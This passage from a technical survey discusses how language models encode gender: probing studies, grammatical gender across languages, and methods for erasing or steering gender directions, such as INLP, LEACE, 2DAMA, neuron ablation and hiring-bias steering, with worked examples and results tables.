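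They then added "Sign off as [name]" to each request, using ten common women's names and ten common men's names. The table shows how difficult GPT-4's job applications were to read. A higher reading ease score means simpler text, and the grade level is roughly the number of years of US schooling a reader needs.

| Wording of the request | Sign-off name | Reading ease | Grade level |
|---|---|---|---|
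| Associated with women | Woman's | 34.2 | 13.4 |
| Associated with women | Man's | 34.4 | 13.2 |
| Associated with men | Woman's | 31.0 | 13.7 |
| Associated with men | Man's | 30.4 | 13.7 |

The wording changed the difficulty by about half a school year. The name had no significant effect on difficulty or any other measure of complexity, for any type of document. Linear probes on Llama-3.2-3B could still identify the wording with 98.8% accuracy and the gender of the name with 71.7%, and both probes did best at layer 5. Van Koevering and Field conclude that the network encodes the name's gender but doesn't use it to shape the answer.

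The gender of a letter's writer is a plausible real example of information that a probe can decode but the model doesn't use. The model has to retain the writer's name to sign the letter, and the name usually indicates a gender. A probe could therefore decode the gender even if no later layer used it.

The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because the answers in the table came from GPT-4 and the activations came from Llama. Names might affect Llama's answers, or GPT-4 might not represent their gender in the same way. The study also measured only some properties of the output, mainly complexity and style, and a model can use a direction for one task but ignore it for another. If the request had been for a biography of the signer, for example, the name would presumably have determined the pronouns.

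The two accuracies don't show how strongly the model represents each cue, either. The probes read an average over all the tokens in the prompt. Wording affects many of those tokens, but a name is only one or two, so averaging dilutes the name's effect. A probe at the name itself might do much better than 71.7%. But the study doesn't report keeping any names out of the probe's training, so some of the probe's success may come from recognising twenty particular names.

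The 98.8% figure measures how well a probe separates two styles of rewriting, not how accurately it detects gender. A program that counts words such as "maybe" and "we" could probably separate them fairly well too. Surprisingly, the probe did no better than chance on the averaged token embeddings, which should already contain that information. Human raters also rated the hedged requests less realistic than the direct ones (3.35 versus 4.33 out of 5).

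Van Koevering and Field suggest that models may treat wording as a proxy for gender. But a model could give a simpler answer to a hesitant request without inferring anything about who wrote it. The proxy explanation requires the wording to change the answer through a gender representation. Their abstract places names and wording in the same representational space, which is inconsistent with the main text, where they infer that the two occupy largely orthogonal subspaces. They do not report the angle between the two probes' directions. Both probes work best at layer 5, which is compatible with either description because a layer has room for thousands of directions.

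### Comparing the user with "she" and "he"

No published study seems to have compared a direction for the user's gender with the direction behind third-person pronouns. The two may differ, because a model sometimes has to keep track of both genders at once. When a woman asks for help with a speech about her brother, the model has to write "he" even if it adapts its advice to a woman. If it represented both genders on the same direction at the same position, they would interfere with each other. It could avoid this by using the same direction at different positions, with attention selecting the right one, or by using separate directions for the user and for other people.

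Chen and colleagues' control vector would make this easy to test. A researcher could use it to push the model's representation of the user towards "female" in a conversation about someone's brother, then record the " she" minus " he" difference where the next word should be the brother's pronoun. If the model's advice changes but the pronoun doesn't, the user's gender can be changed separately from the pronoun's. If " she" becomes much more likely, the two representations probably overlap. The vectors for age and education would be useful controls, because a large push in any direction might disturb the pronoun.

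### When tables have gender

In languages with grammatical gender, every noun belongs to a class, and articles, adjectives and pronouns agree with it. A table is feminine in French ("la table") and masculine in German ("der Tisch"). The class of a noun for a person usually matches the person's gender, but the German word for "girl", "Mädchen", is neuter.

A masculine word does not necessarily refer to a man. French traditionally uses masculine nouns for mixed groups and for people of unknown gender. Doyen and Todirascu (2026), in *Man Made Language Models?*, tested six models on general French prompts and found such masculine generics in about 28% of responses when the prompt contained none, and in about 79% when it contained at least one. A "masculine" feature in a French text could reflect a man, a mixed group or an object whose French noun is masculine, such as a book ("le livre").

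In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for grammatical features that several languages share. They studied Llama-3-8B, trained mostly on English, and Aya-23-8B, built for 23 languages. For each language, they trained probes at a middle layer to detect concepts such as masculine gender or past tense, using sentences with grammatical labels on every word. The gender labels cover nouns for objects as well as people.

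They then trained sparse autoencoders on the same layer and estimated which features most affected each probe. One feature, number 22860, was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender. Across all the concepts, removing the features shared by at least two languages lowered the probes' accuracy for Llama to 61% on average. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it to 64%.

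This is good evidence that the probes for different languages depend on the same features, but not that the model uses those features to choose words, because the measurements concern the probes' output. Brinkmann and colleagues noticed that some features with a large effect on a probe had no similar effect on what the model wrote. The features may also represent more than gender. Those for masculine gender and singular number overlapped by 40.6%, compared with an average of 13.9% between concepts, perhaps because words such as French "il" express both.

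In a separate experiment, the researchers set one gender feature in Llama to a multiple of its highest normal value while the model translated between English, French and German. This often changed the gender in the translation. The gender examples all had a person's name followed by a pronoun, such as "When Sarah was at the park, she" or the French and German equivalents. The experiment therefore supports a shared feature for the gender of people, but it didn't test whether the same feature controls the grammatical gender of nouns for objects, such as the feminine French noun "table".

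### Transfer between languages

Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) tested transfer more directly in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*. They used DAS to find a single direction that flips the pronoun in one language, for example from "he" to "she" after "James lied because". They then swapped activations' positions along that direction in other languages, such as Italian, where the choice is between "lui" and "lei". They did this in four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters.

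The directions worked across languages in all four models, clearly better than in two controls. One control tested unrelated words instead of pronouns, and the other applied the gender direction to different grammatical tasks, such as singular and plural verbs. Transfer was stronger between languages with more similar grammar, but it also occurred between languages with different scripts.

A direction could pass this test by linking translations of particular words, such as "she" and "lei", without representing gender more generally. Boguraev and colleagues checked for this in the other grammatical tasks by requiring different output words, but they found no replacements for gendered pronouns that worked across languages. They also argue that a direction based on translation wouldn't transfer better between similar languages. That argument is less convincing, because their analysis shows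 that grammatically similar languages also share more tokens and more related words.

The amount of training text may matter too. Boguraev and colleagues conclude that it has little influence on transfer, but gender is an exception in their data. In mGPT, the model they checked, a language's overall transfer score on the gender task correlated at 0.72 with the amount of text in that language, compared with 0.23 and 0.20 for the other two tasks. With at most 13 languages per task, none of these correlations is very reliable.

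Grammatical number transfers between languages in a similar way. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, used 50 English examples to find a direction in Gemma 2B that distinguishes singular from plural subjects, then used it to flip the number of Spanish verbs. But the difference between one and more than one is the same in English and Spanish, and a person's gender doesn't depend on the language either. The grammatical gender of the word for "table" does depend on the language, so neither result implies that gender directions for objects transfer.

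In German, "er" means "he" but also refers to masculine nouns such as "Tisch" (table), so a researcher could test whether a model represents the two kinds of gender together. They could take the direction that switches the pronoun between "er" and "sie" after the names Lukas and Hannah, then apply it to sentences about a table and a fork ("Gabel", which is feminine). If the pronoun switches there too, the model's representations of personal and grammatical gender at least partly overlap.

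### What German articles reveal

In *Understanding or Memorizing?*, Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026) studied grammatical gender through the German words for "the". The choice of word depends on the noun's gender and its case, which marks its role in the sentence. The nominative case, for example, marks the subject.

| | Nominative | Accusative | Dative | Genitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | der | den | dem | des |
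| Neuter | das | das | dem | des |
| Feminine | die | die | der | der |

The German article "der" is used with a masculine subject, but also with a feminine noun in the dative or genitive. If a model chose articles using only its internal representations of gender and case, a researcher should be able to alter one use of "der" without affecting the others.

Drechsel and colleagues' method, GRADIEND, edits the model's weights instead of its activations. It computes how each weight would have to change to make a different grammatical article more likely, then trains a small network to compress these changes into one number and expand that number into a single weight update. They trained a separate update for each change of gender or case and tested the updates in six models.

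The updates spilled over into other uses of the same article. One update for GermanBERT concerned only feminine nouns, changing genitive "der" to accusative "die". It raised the probability of "die" by 1.85 percentage points in the genitive, as intended, but also by 0.66 points for masculine subjects, compared with 0.18 points in text without articles. Updates for the same pair of articles also changed many of the same weights. Among the 1,000 weights that each update changed most, the most similar pair of updates shared 75–90% on average, compared with 39% in a control group with different pairs of articles.

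Drechsel and colleagues conclude that the models rely at least partly on memorised associations rather than on grammatical rules alone. But a model that follows rules perfectly could produce the same results, because it would still need some late step that turns gender and case into "der" or "die". An update at that step would affect every use of "der" and involve the same weights each time. GRADIEND's training doesn't rule this out, because it never penalises an update for changing other uses of an article.

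The effects were also small, typically below one percentage point, because the researchers limited the updates to avoid damaging the models' general ability. They had to add a classifier to the autoregressive models, since a German article comes before the noun that determines its gender. With that classifier, Llama 3.2, the largest model tested, didn't show one of the clearest kinds of spillover. Drechsel and colleagues take this as a possible sign that larger models memorise less, though the added classifier could also explain it.

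## Steering and removing gender directions

Removing a gender direction is a way to reduce bias, and it also tests how general the direction is. If a model has one gender direction, deleting it should change every gendered prediction and leave other predictions unchanged. If the model represents the stereotype that nurses are women separately from the fact that sisters are female, a researcher should be able to delete the stereotype and keep the fact.

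### Deleting one direction at a time

Bolukbasi and colleagues projected one gender direction out of word embeddings, but Gonen and Goldberg could still find gender in what was left.

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, therefore repeat the step. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict gender, projects its direction out, trains a new classifier on what is left, and continues until no classifier beats guessing. After $n$ rounds, the result is

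$$P = P_n \cdots P_2 P_1$$

where $P_i x = x - \frac{w_i \cdot x}{\lVert w_i \rVert^2}\, w_i$ and $w_i$ holds the weights of the $i$-th classifier. They ran 35 rounds on word embeddings, using 7,500 masculine-leaning words, 7,500 feminine-leaning words and 7,500 neutral ones. The accuracy of a linear classifier at telling the two genders apart fell from 100% to 49.3%. They conclude that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions.

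The number of rounds is a poor guide to the number of directions, though. Take four names with two-number activations: Mary (3, 1), Rita (−1, 1), John (1, −1) and Gary (−3, −1). The second number gives the gender. The first depends on both gender and how common the name is (Mary and John are common, Rita and Gary are rare). A classifier with weights $w = (0, 1)$ gets all four right, and projecting out $w$ leaves (3, 0), (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (−3, 0). The women's average is still higher than the men's, so a second classifier can use the first number. Removing that too puts all four names at (0, 0).

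INLP had to remove two directions here, although replacing a man's name with a woman's changes the activation along only one, (1, 1). It also erased information about how common the names are. The classifier's direction worked well for detecting gender, but it was the wrong direction to remove in order to erase gender.

### Making the averages equal

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that no linear classifier can improve on a constant guess at telling women's names from men's if and only if the two groups have the same average vector. A linear classifier's average output for a group of names is its output at the group's average vector, so when the two average vectors are equal, the average outputs are too. Because the usual training losses are convex, the classifier can then do no better than ignore the activation.

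With two genders, removing a single direction is therefore enough: the difference between the two averages. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, found that removing this direction blocked linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the other relationships between words less.

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change to the activations:

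$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P_{W\Sigma_{xz}} W\,(x - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation, and $W$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. $\Sigma_{xz}$ is the covariance between activations and gender labels, $P_{W\Sigma_{xz}}$ projects onto the rescaled directions that covary with gender, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. With two genders and an invertible covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the formula becomes

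$$r(x) = x - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x - \mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta}\;\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the women's average minus the men's. LEACE reads gender along $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ but subtracts along $\delta$, so it treats reading and changing as separate jobs, as Park and colleagues do at the unembedding.

For the four names, $\delta$ is (2, 2) and $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ points along (0, 1). LEACE therefore subtracts the second number times (1, 1).

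| Method | Mary | Rita | John | Gary | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) | (−3, −1) | – |
| INLP, one round | (3, 0) | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | (−3, 0) | 1 |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 6 |
| Projecting out $\delta$ | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | 4 |
| LEACE | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) | 2 |

In the last two rows, Mary's activation is the same as John's and Rita's is the same as Gary's, so a classifier can no longer tell female names from male ones but can still tell common names from rare ones. LEACE does this with half the mean squared change of the ordinary projection.

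### What linear erasure leaves behind

Real activations are rarely so tidy. Suppose that women's names lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and men's names at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both averages are (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing. But the size of $x_1 + x_2$ is 2 for every woman and 0 for every man, and two ordinary neurons can compute it:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 - x_2)$$

A later MLP layer could therefore turn the remaining gender information back into a direction. Ravfogel and colleagues found that after INLP had reduced linear classifiers to chance accuracy on their embeddings, a network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy.

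The guarantee doesn't even cover every use of a linear score. In this example, a cutoff on $x_1 + x_2$ can still classify three of the four names correctly, because the guarantee applies to convex losses and accuracy isn't one. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about measures that rank people by a score.

*Shielded Representations* (2023) tries to remove nonlinear information by using the gradients of neural network classifiers to choose what to project out. Nonlinear erasers built against one family of classifiers have failed against others, and Belrose and colleagues conjecture that blocking all nonlinear classifiers without badly damaging the activations is intractable. However, finding information with a classifier, linear or nonlinear, doesn't show that the language model uses it.

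Another gap appears when gender is correlated with something worth keeping. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of nurses and professors, and women are 90% of the nurses and 10% of the professors. One number in the activation, $p$, is 1 for nurses and −1 for professors, and another, $g$, is 1 for women and −1 for men. LEACE sets the gender number to zero and changes the profession number to $p - 0.8g$:

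| | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Professor | −1.8 | −0.2 |

Women and men both average zero over the whole dataset, as the theorem requires. But among nurses, the profession number now predicts gender perfectly. With some noise, a classifier would mistake female nurses for professors more often than it would male nurses.

This may help explain what happened when Belrose and colleagues removed gender from BERT's representations of biographies. For each profession, they measured the gap between women and men in how often a classifier identified the profession correctly. Erasure lowered the typical gap from 0.198 to 0.084 and accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they retrained the classifier on the representations with gender removed, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap went back up to 0.158.

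Ravfogel and colleagues anticipated this problem. In their fairness experiments, they trained each round's gender classifier on people from a single profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* similarly argues for blocking gender within each group that matters to the task.

If gender is erased at only one layer of a language model, later layers can also recompute it from other positions. Belrose and colleagues address this by applying LEACE to the input of every layer, which they call concept scrubbing. They tested it on parts of speech rather than gender. Scrubbing raised LLaMA-7B's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while deleting random directions had no effect. An older method that also blocks linear classifiers raised the error to 3.24, which suggests that much of its damage was unrelated to parts of speech. Similarly, a method that removes more than gender would make a model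 seem to rely on gender more than it does.

### Switching off gender neurons

Veloso and Schütze directly tested how removal affects predictions. They took the neurons that contribute most when a model guesses "female" or "male" from a stereotype, set 10 or 50 of them to zero, and ran the model on prompts they hadn't used to find the neurons. They compared the expected word with the word for the other gender and a neutral word, either "they" or "person". The table gives the average share of each in Llama-3.1-8B.

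| Prompts | Neurons zeroed | Expected word | Other gender | Neutral word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical | 0 | 67.7% | 28.9% | 3.4% |
| Stereotypical | 50 | 47.0% | 23.8% | 29.2% |
| Factual | 0 | 91.5% | 7.2% | 1.3% |
| Factual | 50 | 79.9% | 12.4% | 7.8% |

Zeroing 50 random neurons barely changed these figures, so the damage to factual gender comes from zeroing these particular neurons. The targeted edit changed the share of stereotyped completions on StereoSet from 65.3% to 62.6%, which isn't statistically significant. A researcher who checked only StereoSet would have missed both the reduction in stereotyping and the loss of factual gender.

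The expected word's probability fell by 21 points on stereotypical prompts and 12 on factual ones, so the overlap between the two kinds of gender seems partial. But on stereotypical prompts, all of the lost probability moved to the neutral word, and the other gender's word also became less likely. If we count only the two gendered words, the expected word's share fell from 70% to 66% on stereotypical prompts and from 93% to 87% on factual ones, a slightly larger drop for factual gender.

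So these neurons may partly promote gendered words regardless of gender. Something similar seems to happen in OLMo-7B. Veloso and Schütze zeroed five of its neurons and counted the parts of speech among the ten most likely next tokens on stereotypical prompts. Personal pronouns fell from 308 to 130, and base-form verbs rose from 232 to 344.

Setting a neuron to zero also removes whatever it adds on every prompt. When Veloso and Schütze instead replaced the 50 activations in Llama with their averages, the figure for the expected word fell only to 61.5% on stereotypical prompts and 88.2% on factual ones. In OLMo, the same change caused a larger drop on factual prompts (from 90.1% to 57.5%) than on stereotypical ones (from 63.7% to 49.8%). Whether factual or stereotypical gender is affected more therefore depends on the model and the replacement value. In both models, though, neurons chosen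 for a stereotype task also support factual gender.

### The price of treating John like Mary

Dunefsky and Cohan reached a similar conclusion using a direction instead of neurons. Their debiasing test, the double-strength move along the occupation vector, gave men's names nearly the same occupation scores as women's, but it also made GPT-Neo prefer " she" for the men. They suggest that this kind of intervention may inevitably make a model worse when the model uses the same features for desirable and undesirable outputs.

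The test changes men's names more than debiasing requires, because it gives them the women's bias instead of a neutral score. Moving them halfway would be fairer. But the pronoun scores of men's and women's names were almost exactly opposite, so if both tasks respond in proportion to the size of the edit, even the halfway edit would remove the model's preference for " he" after John, leaving about even odds of " he" and " she".

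### Trying to keep factual gender

Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025), in *Dual Debiasing*, try to avoid this trade-off. They want the model to give balanced pronouns after "The salesperson laughed because" but still predict " he" after "The king laughed because".

The 2DAMA method edits the weights of MLP layers. It fills 11 sentence templates with 219 stereotyped professions to find the stereotypical gender signal, and with 13 pairs such as "king" and "queen" to find the factual one. For each prompt, it computes the layer output that would make a gendered word most likely. It then uses a version of LEACE to remove the correlation between that output and the layer's response to the profession, and builds the resulting projection into the weights.

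They prove that erasing the stereotypical signal leaves the factual one intact if the two lie in orthogonal subspaces and are independent given the activation. They call this assumption strong and unlikely to hold, and their practical method lacks this guarantee. It measures how strongly each direction correlates with each signal, then erases some directions but keeps those that are mainly factual. They set the threshold at 0.05. If this is the ratio of stereotypical to factual correlation, as its name suggests, the method keeps a direction only when its correlation with the factual signal is at least 20 times its correlation with the stereotypical one.

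To measure the result, they fit a line to the difference between the probabilities of " he" and " she" for professions not used in the edit:

$$P(\text{he}) - P(\text{she}) = a_s x_s + a_f x_f + b_0$$

$x_s$ and $x_f$ are human ratings of how masculine each word is by stereotype and by definition, respectively. A successful edit would lower $a_s$ and leave $a_f$ unchanged. The table compares 2DAMA with a version that uses ordinary LEACE and isn't designed to protect factual gender.

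| Model | Edit | Stereotypical, $a_s$ | Factual, $a_f$ | $a_f / a_s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 0.234 | 0.311 | 1.33 |
| | LEACE version | 0.118 | 0.171 | 1.45 |
| | 2DAMA | 0.128 | 0.187 | 1.46 |
| Llama 2 13B | None | 0.244 | 0.322 | 1.32 |
| | LEACE version | 0.098 | 0.159 | 1.62 |
| | 2DAMA | 0.119 | 0.206 | 1.73 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 0.262 | 0.333 | 1.27 |
| | LEACE version | 0.084 | 0.157 | 1.87 |
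| | 2DAMA | 0.140 | 0.209 | 1.49 |

2DAMA lowers the stereotypical coefficient by 45–51%, but it also lowers the factual one by 36–40%, so the paper's description of factual gender as preserved is generous. The extra step keeps more factual gender than the LEACE version does, but also more of the stereotype. In Llama 3, the LEACE version is more selective than 2DAMA by the ratio in the last column.

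Results were better on WinoBias, where the gap in Llama 3's accuracy between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences fell from 36.8 to 18.7 points. The model also lost 3.6 and 2.0 points on two sets of science questions.

These numbers are only roughly comparable with Veloso and Schütze's. The models are closely related and the GKnow benchmark reuses the 11 templates, but Veloso and Schütze switch off 50 neurons, while the 2DAMA study edits the weights of nine layers. The most comparable measure in the two studies is the gap between masculine and feminine probabilities. Switching off the 50 neurons in Llama shrank this gap by 66% on stereotypical prompts and 59% on factual ones. In Llama 3, 2DAMA shrank it by 47% and 37%, and the LEACE version by 68% and 53%. Editing weights may separate stereotypical from factual gender a little better than switching off neurons, but all of these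 edits remove a good deal of both.

### Hiring decisions

Some tasks don't need factual gender. A model that screens job applicants doesn't need the applicant's gender to answer "yes" or "no", so an edit that removes both kinds of gender might do no harm there.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models real résumés with names changed to signal race and gender. With simple prompts, instructions not to discriminate kept bias close to zero. Bias returned when the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, consistently favouring Black candidates over white candidates and women over men. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

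They took their race and gender directions from a different source, a set of short decision scenarios that a language model had written. For each attribute and layer, they subtracted one group's average activation from the other's, divided each coordinate by its standard deviation and scaled the result to length 1. Call this direction $u$. While the model reads a résumé, they move every activation $v$ to the midpoint $b$ between the two groups' average positions along $u$:

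$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

If activations average 10 along $u$ for men and 12 for women, moving them all to the midpoint, 11, keeps them in their usual range, but moving them to 0 doesn't. In early trials, moving them to 0 left Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

The edit reduced bias to under 1 point in most settings and under 2.5 points in all of them. The detailed figures in the main paper are for race. In Mistral Small 24B, for example, company details raised the advantage of Black candidates from 2 to 11 points, and the edit removed most of it. Karvonen and Marks report similar but generally smaller effects for gender.

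The loss in general ability varied by model. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, Mistral Small 24B lost 0.1 points, Gemma-2 27B 0.5, Gemma-3 27B 1.1 and Gemma-3 12B 3.7. In settings without bias, the share of candidates accepted changed by at most 1.8 points.

The directions came from short artificial scenarios but worked on long, real résumés, which is good evidence that they are fairly general. The race direction also reduced bias when the only clue was attendance at a historically Black college. By contrast, in a study by Nguyen and Tan that Karvonen and Marks cite, race subspaces found with distributed alignment search cut bias by about half and transferred poorly between prompt templates.

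The edit doesn't meet Belrose and colleagues' condition for blocking linear classifiers, because dividing by the standard deviations usually makes $u$ point in a different direction from the difference in averages. A probe might therefore still find gender in the edited activations. The hiring decisions still became nearly equal, so a model may stop acting on an attribute even if a probe can detect it.

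Karvonen and Marks say they aren't trying to erase the concept of gender, but they didn't test how their edit affects factual gender, and MMLU wouldn't be much of a test of that either. The edit applies at every token and layer, so it could well affect pronouns. A simple test would be to ask the edited model to write a reference letter for Mary and check which pronouns it uses.

### Why steering fails on some inputs

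In Dunefsky and Cohan's double-strength test, the average occupation scores ended up almost equal, but the typical prompt missed its target by 1.3 because some scores were too high and others too low.

Braun searched Llama-2-7B-Chat for geometric properties that predict such failures. The steering vector was the average difference in activations between paired examples with and without a behaviour. The useful predictors were how well the two groups separate along this vector and how closely the differences for individual pairs match its direction.

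Suppose two pairs both differ by (2, 0). The average difference is (2, 0), and its cosine with each difference is 1. If the pairs instead differ by (2, 3) and (2, −3), the average is the same, but the cosines are only 0.55. Adding (2, 0) moves each example less than halfway along the change it needs. Braun found that steering was more reliable on datasets where the differences agreed more closely, and concludes that steering fails when a single direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour.

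Braun also built vectors from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and a behaviour that was hard to steer with one tended to be hard to steer with the others. A low cosine similarity between two gender directions is therefore weak evidence that they do different things, and a researcher has to test each one on the other's prompts to find out.

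For gender, a researcher could easily check how closely the individual differences agree by computing them for pairs such as Mary and John, "sister" and "brother", and "nurse" and "mechanic", then comparing each with the average. If the occupation pairs agree with one another but not with the names, a vector built from names should steer stereotypes less reliably.
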